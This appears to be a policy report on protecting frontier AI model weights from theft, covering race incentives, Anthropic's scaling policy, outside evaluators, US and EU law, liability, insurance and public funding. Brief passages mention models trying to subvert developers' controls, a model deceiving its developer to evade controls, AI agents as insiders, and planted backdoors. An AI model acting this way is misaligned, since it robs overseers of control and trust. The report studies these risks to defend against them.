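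A company that writes its own risk report can choose which weaknesses to admit. thezvi finds the existing reports valuable, partly because they contain embarrassing admissions, but doesn't see how a law could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

Some secrecy also improves security. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company. The change gives a spy fewer chances to read the reports, but it also leaves fewer employees who can notice if the public version is misleading.

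Inviting outsiders in only partly solves the problem. In autumn 2026 METR spent more than two months studying how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, using internal data and staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then removed much of the evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A company could give the same reasons for withholding a detailed account of how it guards its weights, and would have a better one, since the account could help someone steal them.

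## Agreements between developers, and how to check them

The secrecy that protects a company's weights also makes it hard to convince rivals that the weights are secure. This is a problem for competitor-contingent commitments, in which a company promises to apply a protection if it can confirm that its rivals apply it too.

### What a conditional promise changes

In the two-company example, each company gets 45 if both have strong security and 25 if both have ordinary security. If only one has strong security, it gets 20 and its rival gets 50. Suppose the companies can see each other's security, and each promises to keep its own strong for as long as the other does. A company that drops to ordinary security can no longer get 50, because its rival would respond by doing the same. Each company is now choosing between 45 and 25, so both prefer strong security.

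If each company waits for the other to go first, both can still keep ordinary security without breaking their promises. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which both companies want the same outcome but each needs to know that the other will act. A common starting date would help.

The companies also need a shared standard, because a promise to match a rival's "strong security" means little if each company defines the term differently. They need proof that the others comply and need to know in advance what will happen if one doesn't.

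Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. Suppose that when a company secretly keeps ordinary security, inspectors have probability q of catching it early enough for its rival to respond fully. Cheating is worth 50 − 25q on average and keeping the promise is worth 45, so keeping the promise is better if q is above 20 percent. If the inspectors notice only halfway through the race, the cheat keeps half the advantage, and q has to be above 40 percent. A bigger prize also makes cheating more tempting. If the prize is 200 instead of 100, even early inspections have to catch more than half of all cheats.

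False alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest. If inspectors catch half of the cheats early but wrongly accuse an honest company with probability f, honesty is worth 45 − 20f. Honesty stops being the better choice when f reaches 37.5 percent.

### Anthropic's Appendix A

The main real example is Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version of July 2026. It covers three situations.

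| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument | To delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do, as far as it can tell |
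| One competitor has a better protection | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

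Anthropic itself judges whether any of these situations has arisen, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Zinner reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to fall short of this threshold but called that judgement uncertain. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but it based that claim on future models. However, Appendix A also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so Anthropic may be close to satisfying its own side of the trigger.

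The condition concerning Anthropic's rivals probably isn't met. The leading companies are so close that clear evidence of a comfortable lead would be hard to find. OpenAI is also reportedly rated at SL3 or just below, so it is hard to believe that every close competitor could withstand the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Appendix A therefore requires no delay in a close race between companies with mediocre security, which is roughly the present situation. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it chose to delay its next model without being required to.

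In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the think tank GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause, much like OpenAI's, that let the company lower its protections if a rival was careless. The 2026 rewrite made the lower protections the default. If every developer copied the new version, all of them could stay at the lower level without breaking their promises.

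Williams and Freund still think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise it won't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because the admission would have triggered very expensive measures. Anthropic's announcement in November, when much less depended on whether it had reached one, is consistent with that argument.

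Appendix A is weakest on defection. Anthropic would no longer have to match a careful rival that became careless, but it doesn't promise to give the rival a warning or time to fix the problem. A staged response would be safer because one false alarm would be less likely to end the agreement. For example, a company could notify its rival privately, allow a month for repairs, and withdraw its own protections only after a second failed inspection.

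### When rivals stop being threats

An agreement could also reduce how much security each company needs. Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models protect them against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

The reasoning seems to be that a thief inside the regime would have to guard and restrict the stolen model as carefully as its owner did. The theft would still hurt the owner's business, but it would be much less likely to lead to a catastrophe. The necessary security level therefore depends on who remains outside the regime. If only criminals and industrial spies remained outside, SL3 might be enough.

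An agreement not to steal from one another could in principle let developers spend less on security, but it would save little if only companies joined. Rival companies are not the strongest attackers, and an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not bind foreign intelligence services. It would save a lot only if the most capable states joined and complied. A state could also sign and secretly keep stealing from developers that had relaxed their defences.

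### Proof that doesn't help a thief

AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans, argues that a company can't demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. To reassure them, the company needs to show how strong its security is without revealing how it works, and there are several ways to try.

In a confidential audit, the company shows an auditor everything, and the auditor publishes only a conclusion. With RAND's SL3 list, the auditor could report that all 262 controls were in place without describing the network. If some were missing, the auditor could name them only after the company had added them. But an audit can miss an attack that nobody put on the list, a copy of the weights that the company forgot to mention, or a control that staff switch off a month later. The company also usually pays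 the auditor, which was the problem with the lenient evaluators Anderson described.

A company could hire a red team to try to reach its model weights, then publish the team's size, its budget, how long it had and whether it succeeded, while keeping the route secret. If a team with the resources of an SL3 attacker failed, that would be direct evidence that the company meets SL3.

Failed break-in attempts by hired testers would not be strong evidence that a company is secure. If each attempt had a 26 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, so ten failures can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. Hired testers also can't show that a company has reached SL5, because they are much less capable than the best state hackers.

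In hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running. An outsider can check the signature without entering the building or seeing the weights. A device that caps outgoing data could sign a daily total in the same way. These checks can run continuously, unlike an auditor's visits. But they cover only the machines that take part, so they would not detect a forgotten copy on an old server or an employee who carried out a drive. An attacker who extracted the key could also sign false statements.

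Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, ideally with about the same access as its employees. They might notice that employees share logins, or that the second reviewer under a two-person rule approves everything within seconds. An auditor with a checklist could easily miss both. However, evaluators see only the teams and systems the company opens to them, and people may behave better when an evaluator is present.

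No single method covers everything, but attestation and embedded evaluators complement each other fairly well because attestation checks machines and evaluators can observe people.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of how confidential review works in practice, although it concerns research speed rather than security. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still say where material had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what they have to take on trust because they can't check it.

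METR's reviewers were able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Redactions might matter less in a security agreement, because a rival mainly needs to know whether the company passed.

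### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent auditors or evaluators. By late November they had announced the following arrangements.

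| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessment | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow access, and publication needs approval |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model testing and behaviour | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
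| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Access agreed for each assessment |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

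Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company computers, office space and about the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction publicly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

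The arrangement with Accenture is less independent. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival would have good reason to discount a favourable report from Accenture.

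OpenAI's programme is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

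None of the announced projects focuses mainly on whether a thief could take the weights. Apollo's work and METR's assessments at OpenAI are relevant to the danger of a model acting as an insider, and METR's broader role at Anthropic could expand to cover theft. For now, the evaluators don't give either company a way to confirm the other's security level.

METR could check a security agreement between the two companies, because it already works with both. If it hired security specialists, it could check each company against RAND's SL3 list and tell the other only whether it had passed. But a spy who got into METR might learn the weak points of both.

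### Saying what security they would want without rivals

Companies could also state what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, as AI Lab Watch suggests. Such a statement is much easier to produce than proof. When companies fall short of that standard, they should admit it and call for every frontier developer to improve together.

Such statements would show whether a company has weak security because it thinks the danger is small or because it fears falling behind. An agreement might solve only the second problem. The statements would also show whether developers already want roughly the same standard. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, which are close to what AI Lab Watch asked for, call for roughly SL4 once AI can dramatically accelerate research. Google DeepMind's earlier framework recommended about the same level for AI that does research with almost no human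 involvement.

This agreement on SL4 may be too modest. AI Lab Watch thinks most of the benefit of strong security requires SL5, and expected companies to choose SL5 for AI as useful as making their employees ten times faster. A company could also make such statements to look responsible, naming a high standard that it knows its rivals will never agree to. The statement is more believable if the company also pays for preparations that take a long time, such as building shielded rooms, so that it could later meet the standard quickly.

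### What the industry shares

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have joined a voluntary arrangement for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The Forum also publishes technical guidance and has allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations.

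This can make defence cheaper, because if one member discovers how an intruder got in, the other five can look for the same weakness. But Meserole describes no system in which members verify each other's security or promise to reach a common level. Sharing a warning about an attacker is also much easier than admitting to a competitor that one's defences failed.

### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to keep model weights off laptops should be fairly safe, since it doesn't limit what the companies sell or charge. An agreement to postpone new models until every company reaches SL4 is riskier, because it could look like a plan to limit supply. Inspections could also create antitrust risk if the companies used them to learn each other's launch dates or computing power.

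Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. His request shows that the industry wants more certainty, but it isn't evidence that the law has blocked a security agreement. Companies can reduce the legal risk by having an independent assessor share a result without the commercial details. They can also ask the US Justice Department for its view before they sign an agreement. Anthropic published Appendix A on its own, so it didn't need a contract with its rivals.

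### Developers outside the agreement

Foreign developers might overtake companies that slow down together. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If strict rules cut American research to two thirds of its former speed and Chinese research moved at that former speed, a six-month American lead would be gone after 18 months, and a twelve-month lead after three years.

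Chinese developers might slow down too if stolen weights and insights had been helping them. But an agreement on weight security would not stop distillation, because anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers. Meserole warns that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Developers would need to share information about suspicious customers as well as protect their servers.

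Open-weight developers pose a different problem because they publish their weights for anyone to download. If an open model is as good as the best secret one, a thief gains very little by stealing the secret one. An open-weight developer with a highly capable model could also prevent the careful-competitors clause in Appendix A from applying, since it could hardly argue that it had protected that model against theft. While open models remain behind the frontier, security still delays thieves' access to frontier capabilities, but an agreement that ignored open models would become less valuable as the gap closed.

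### Small firms

Large companies can also use a common standard to keep small ones out of the market. Suppose the required security costs $1 billion a year. That is 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $100 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $2 billion. The large company might therefore gain from an expensive rule even if the rule did little for security, so small firms have reason to be suspicious when their biggest competitors propose one.

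Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work and says one analysis could cover a whole category of models. The best way to protect small developers is probably to base the rules on what a model can do rather than who made it. A standard for highly capable models would not affect most small firms, because they don't build such models. A small firm that did build one would still need strong security, because a thief could do as much harm with its model as with anyone else's. It could rent space in a larger company's secure data centre, but it would then depend on a competitor.

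## Law, liability and public money

A government can end the race in the two-company example even if the companies don't trust each other. Whatever its rival does, a company gets 5 more with ordinary security than with strong security (50 instead of 45, or 25 instead of 20). Suppose it also has to pay a fine, F, if inspectors catch it with ordinary security, which happens with probability p. Strong security is then the better choice if the expected fine, pF, is above 5. The fine therefore has to satisfy

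F > 5 / p.

The fine has to exceed 10 if inspectors catch half of all offenders, and 50, which is half the prize, if they catch one in ten. With a large enough fine, both companies choose strong security, get 45 each instead of 25, and never pay the fine. A company that expects the law to bind its rivals too may therefore support it.

The fine also has to grow with the prize. If the prize is 200 instead of 100, the slowdown costs a company 30, while strong security still saves it only 10 in expected losses from theft, so the expected fine has to exceed 20. Inspectors' mistakes also raise the required fine. If they wrongly fine careful companies with probability f, the condition for a prize of 100 becomes F > 5 / (p − f).

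Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, so each point in the example is worth $1 billion. Even if inspectors caught every offender, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion. The highest fine for a violation under the American state laws on frontier AI is $3 million.

### What the laws require

The table compares the main legal instruments with a voluntary accord from September 2026. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

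| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires on security | From | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", by default those above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of weights | January 2026 | $1 million |
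| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but "in detail" | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2028 | As in New York |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls and an outside auditor | September 2026 | None |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring security itself, but it doesn't define what level of security is "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to state which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They also promise measures such as keeping a register of every place that holds the model weights and having external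 reviewers check their security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion. This is far below the $5 billion in the example, but the European Commission can also tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Losing European customers could cost a company more than the fine.

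The American state laws are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including how they protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This clause covers tampering and insiders as well as outside thieves, but not algorithmic insights.

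None of the state laws sets a minimum level of security. A company can be fined for breaking the promises in its framework but not for promising too little, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague or modest. The laws also let companies weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's narrowing of its insider rule in May 2025 would have been legal on those terms.

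Still, the laws make promises harder to ignore. Before them, a developer that broke its voluntary safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Now a large developer can be fined for making a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Under all three laws, a company must report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Yet, strangely, the company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

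Earlier versions of the New York and California laws were stricter. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's once required companies to report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state also cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. An analysis by the California Legislature lists similar changes to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. California also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, although outsiders reached Mythos Preview through contractors' access in April 2026.

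New York could close the reporting gap without a new law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets an office in the state's financial regulator consider additional reporting requirements. The office could presumably use this power to require reports of stolen weights even when no one was hurt.

Illinois' main addition is a mandatory audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique to the state. The audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. In the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying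 and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The public gets a redacted version of the auditor's report.

These rules are better than the scheme Anderson described, in which sellers of security products could look for a lenient evaluator. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. A developer that sets only SL2 as its target in the framework can therefore pass by reaching SL2.

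The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes more of the industry's leaders but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In the example, the expected fine for breaking it would be zero. The accord could still affect security if customers or investors punished a company for breaking it, but they would first have to learn that the company had done so.

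### Minimum standards

An inspector needs a more definite standard than "adequate" to judge a company against. The standards companies already use for ordinary computer systems are a poor fit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most common ones, including the international standard ISO 27001 and several from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It found that none was designed for sites that train AI models, though many of their controls still apply.

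One gap in existing standards concerns checkpoints, the snapshots a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and a training run that saved one every hour for two months would create more than 1,400 copies if nobody deleted any. The standards don't adequately cover who may access these files or how to tell whether someone has altered them.

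Conventional security equipment often inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a network, so it misses the huge amounts of data that move between chips inside the data centre during AI training. The servers also have small built-in processors that let administrators control the machines remotely, even below the level of the operating system. An attacker who takes over the network for these processors may be able to control much of the cluster.

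Stopping an intruder can also be expensive, because a company that shuts down a cluster to investigate loses computing time. A company racing its rivals will be tempted to keep training. A standard could reduce this temptation by specifying in advance when a company has to stop.

NIST has started to fill these gaps with a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft lists threats to AI data centres, treating AI agents as potential insiders. It also lists possible defences, such as checking every request, even those from inside the network, recording who uses the models, and requiring human approval for critical actions. Some high-security sites, it adds, could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

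NIST's draft is a long way from a standard an inspector could enforce. It has no security levels, and Guo and Tomlinson don't claim that their list of defences is complete. They also leave the security of buildings, staff and most of the supply chain to other work. For training across several data centres, they describe how attackers could intercept the traffic, whereas the SL5 draft forbids a direct network link between weight enclaves. NIST took comments on its draft until 25 September 2026, so companies may have to wait a good while for the resulting guidelines.

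RAND's SL3 standard of August 2026 is more useful to an inspector now because it lists specific controls. A legislature could require companies to meet it within about a year, which RAND considers feasible. Since it would be odd for a law to follow whatever a private nonprofit publishes, a government agency could adopt a particular version and decide whether to accept later changes. However, SL3 is not meant to stop attacks by leading state agencies.

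IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and input from 21 experts, recommends introducing a security standard in phases. It would start with the best current practices and later add protection against sophisticated states. Governments could make meeting each phase a condition for buying AI services or exporting chips, and companies could use it to show customers and insurers how secure they are. Companies could also start work without waiting for agreement on SL5.

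A voluntary standard can become compulsory through government contracts, without a new AI law. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which procurement rules require federal contractors to implement. SP 800-239, which NIST is still writing, could enter contracts in the same way. Wiley Rein urges companies to ask NIST for flexibility before the standard is finished. That is reasonable if a control doesn't suit a particular network, but too much flexibility could let a careless company meet the standard.

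### Liability

Liability would make a developer pay for harm that its carelessness allows, whereas a fine punishes weak security even if nobody steals anything. In principle, liability could correct the externality completely. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a theft costs the company $10 billion and other people $90 billion. If the company had to pay the full $100 billion, it would spend $2.1 billion on cheap protection, which is the best amount for everyone, instead of $0.61 billion.

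In practice, a developer might expect to pay for very little of the harm done with a model stolen from it. A hospital attacked with a stolen model would have to show which model the attackers used and where they got it. That could be hard because the thief is likely to have removed the safeguards and retrained the model, and the developer may not even know about the theft. The hospital would then have to persuade a court that the developer was careless, and that its carelessness was to blame for a crime committed by somebody else.

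If investigators have a 30 percent chance of tracing an attack to the stolen model, and a court then has a 30 percent chance of making the developer pay, the developer can expect to pay for only 9 percent of the harm to others. Its expected loss from a theft then rises from $10 billion to $18.1 billion, and the security spending that is best for it rises from $0.61 billion to about $0.85 billion. The risk of theft falls from 7.1 percent to 5.3 percent. It would fall to 2.2 percent if the developer had to pay for all the harm.

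Even with this liability, the company would spend nothing on the expensive kind of protection, which costs $10 billion to halve the risk. It would start spending only if it expected to pay for more than about 11 percent of the harm to others. Liability that is hard to enforce therefore does least to encourage the expensive measures that companies are already least likely to buy.

Liability deters less when a theft could do more harm than the developer can pay for. A developer worth $5 billion can pay roughly $5 billion in damages, whether the theft does $10 billion or $1 trillion of harm. Once it expects to go bankrupt, it has no further financial reason to care how much harm is done. A small developer with a dangerous model may therefore respond least to the threat of a lawsuit.

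The new state laws do little to help victims. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their AI laws, and California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. Victims may still be able to sue under other laws, because the New York and Illinois acts leave duties under those laws in place.

A standard could make such lawsuits more predictable. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests that official best practices could help clarify what counts as "reasonable care". For example, if most frontier developers met RAND's SL3 standard, a developer that left out a basic control would have trouble arguing that its security was reasonable. But developers might do no more than the standard requires, since further measures would add less legal protection.

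Some lawmakers want to limit liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer that published both could avoid paying damages. If the protection covered harm from a stolen model, it would remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to protect people outside the company. In return, developers would publish documents that they largely have to publish anyway.

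### Insurance

A government could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims are compensated even if the company can't pay. An insurer also has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. For example, it could offer a discount to companies that pass an SL3 audit, and it would lose money if it accepted a worthless certificate.

But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and hardly any thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. If an insurer thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance per year of paying out $10 billion, its expected cost is $10 million a year. At 5 percent, it is $500 million. The insurer might have to wait decades for enough claims to tell which estimate is closer.

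Losses from weight theft could also happen at the same time. A flaw in a common chip could expose several developers in the same week, and attackers could use one stolen model against thousands of companies that have the same insurer. Insurers can spread the risk of house fires because fires mostly happen independently, but spreading risk protects them much less when a single event produces most of their claims.

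Insurers tend to cap what they pay for such risks or exclude some attackers. A policy that excluded attacks by foreign states would not cover the thefts SL5 is meant to prevent. It could still be useful for ordinary breaches, such as the theft of customer data from Fireworks in October 2026. Such breaches are common enough for insurers to price, and some of the defences against them also protect weights.

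### What public money could buy

Government spending on security doesn't depend on catching offenders or proving who caused a loss. In the expensive version of the Gordon-Loeb example, spending $12.4 billion on protection would prevent about $27.6 billion of expected harm, but the company buys none because it would get only a tenth of that benefit. A government could pay for the protection itself or subsidise it, but the subsidy would have to cover more than half of the price before the company bought any.

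Public research could also lead both companies in the two-company race to adopt strong security by reducing how much it slows them down. Strong security lowers a company's chance of winning that race by 15 percentage points, and companies adopt it once the loss is below 10 points. If a government paid for faster code checks or better chips that cut the loss to 9 points, both companies would choose strong security without any fine. Because every developer could use the results, no single developer has enough reason to pay for them.

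Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 that includes a lot of such research. The White House would coordinate the effort over two to three years, with work on software, hardware, staff, buildings and joint security operations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would look for ways to rewrite insecure software automatically. Other agencies would help companies use the government's existing technology for making hardware hard to tamper with.

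He argues that companies won't do this alone because of externalities and competition. One of his examples is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

The most expensive part is a secure data centre. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous for an ordinary data centre. A full-scale site would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and run it with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

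A small developer could benefit greatly from renting space at a government site, since it couldn't afford such a site itself. But the site would protect only the copies of the model's weights stored inside it. If researchers kept another copy in an ordinary data centre, a spy would target that copy instead.

### Threat intelligence, vetting and tests

Spy agencies know about attacks that companies have never seen, so the government can also help by sharing information. CSET proposes closer exchanges between developers and the national security agencies, perhaps through a dedicated centre for AI like those in other industries. Some intelligence is too sensitive to share because sharing it would reveal how an agency got it, but the agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. Nevo also wants faster clearances for key industry staff so that they can read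 classified warnings.

Companies also need to tell the government about attacks. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about its 2023 breach because it judged that the hacker was acting alone and had no ties to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better able to judge that. IAPS wants companies to report near misses as well as successful attacks.

If companies expect to be punished for every theft they report, a reporting duty gives them a reason not to look for intruders. It would be better to fine them for hiding a theft or leaving out required controls than for detecting a theft. Confidentiality also helps, and the three state laws already keep incident reports out of public records.

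The government is unusually well placed to vet staff, because it can use many sources that private investigators can't legally use. Nevo wants federal agencies to develop screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems and points to rules for the nuclear industry as a precedent. The screening might require changes to employment law, and it would have to be much quicker than an ordinary security clearance.

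The government could also test companies' security. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods such as unknown software flaws and physical break-ins. In some tests, the attackers would start with an employee's credentials, to check whether the defences stop a disloyal insider. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. They would also learn how they would fare against a state, which commercial testers can't show them. The exercises should also test whether staff notice an intruder, because undetected break-ins are the most dangerous.

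### Purchasing

A government can reward security through its own contracts, without regulating the rest of the market. In the two-company example, a contract open only to companies with strong security has the same effect as a fine if the profit on it is worth more than 5 points, or $5 billion at $1 billion a point. According to Nevo, the total value of AI-related federal contracts had reached $4.6 billion by August 2023. That figure is old, but it suggests purchasing alone was then far too small to pay for a major slowdown.

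A government contract could pay for cheaper security measures, and other customers might copy its conditions. The contract would have to cover every copy of a model's weights, not only those on servers that handle government work. Otherwise a company could build one well-protected site for its government customers and leave the same weights poorly protected elsewhere.

IAPS also suggests using export rules to secure the many AI data centres that American companies are building abroad, some of which will be especially exposed to foreign spies. If a licence to export advanced chips depended on meeting a security standard, the government could refuse it before construction was finished. Companies that knew the standard in time could build to it, which would be cheaper than adding security to a finished building.

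### Objections

Critics of security regulation worry that companies will write documents instead of improving their security. The state laws are open to this criticism because they mainly regulate what companies publish. Companies can also redact anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken their security, so readers may learn little. Measures that look excellent in an audit can also fail because staff work around them, as the energy company's employees did.

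Tests could solve this, whereas more documents would not. An attempted break-in shows whether the defences work at the time, and records of who accessed the weights show whether staff follow the rules when no auditor is around. Whistleblowers can report that a developer is not following its framework. The Illinois act protects employees who report a violation if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Such protections make detection more likely, so a government can deter violations with a smaller fine.

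Rules can also go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this complaint about California's law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argued that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce minimum standards. Each year, California's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions, but those definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, not how well companies must protect model weights.

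Even the thresholds may become outdated quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. An equally capable model would fall outside the state laws. Requirements that specify the kind of attacker a company must stop should last longer than ones that specify a technology, but compliance is harder to check. A sensible compromise would be for the law to specify the kind of attacker and for an agency to update the list of controls.

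The state laws exempt developers with no more than $500 million in yearly revenue from the security clause. This reduces the burden on start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had many customers. Its weights would be as useful to a thief as a large company's, and perhaps easier to steal. California's legislators recognised that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, which might then require another law. Public help with vetting or secure computing would let a government lower the threshold without putting these companies out of business.

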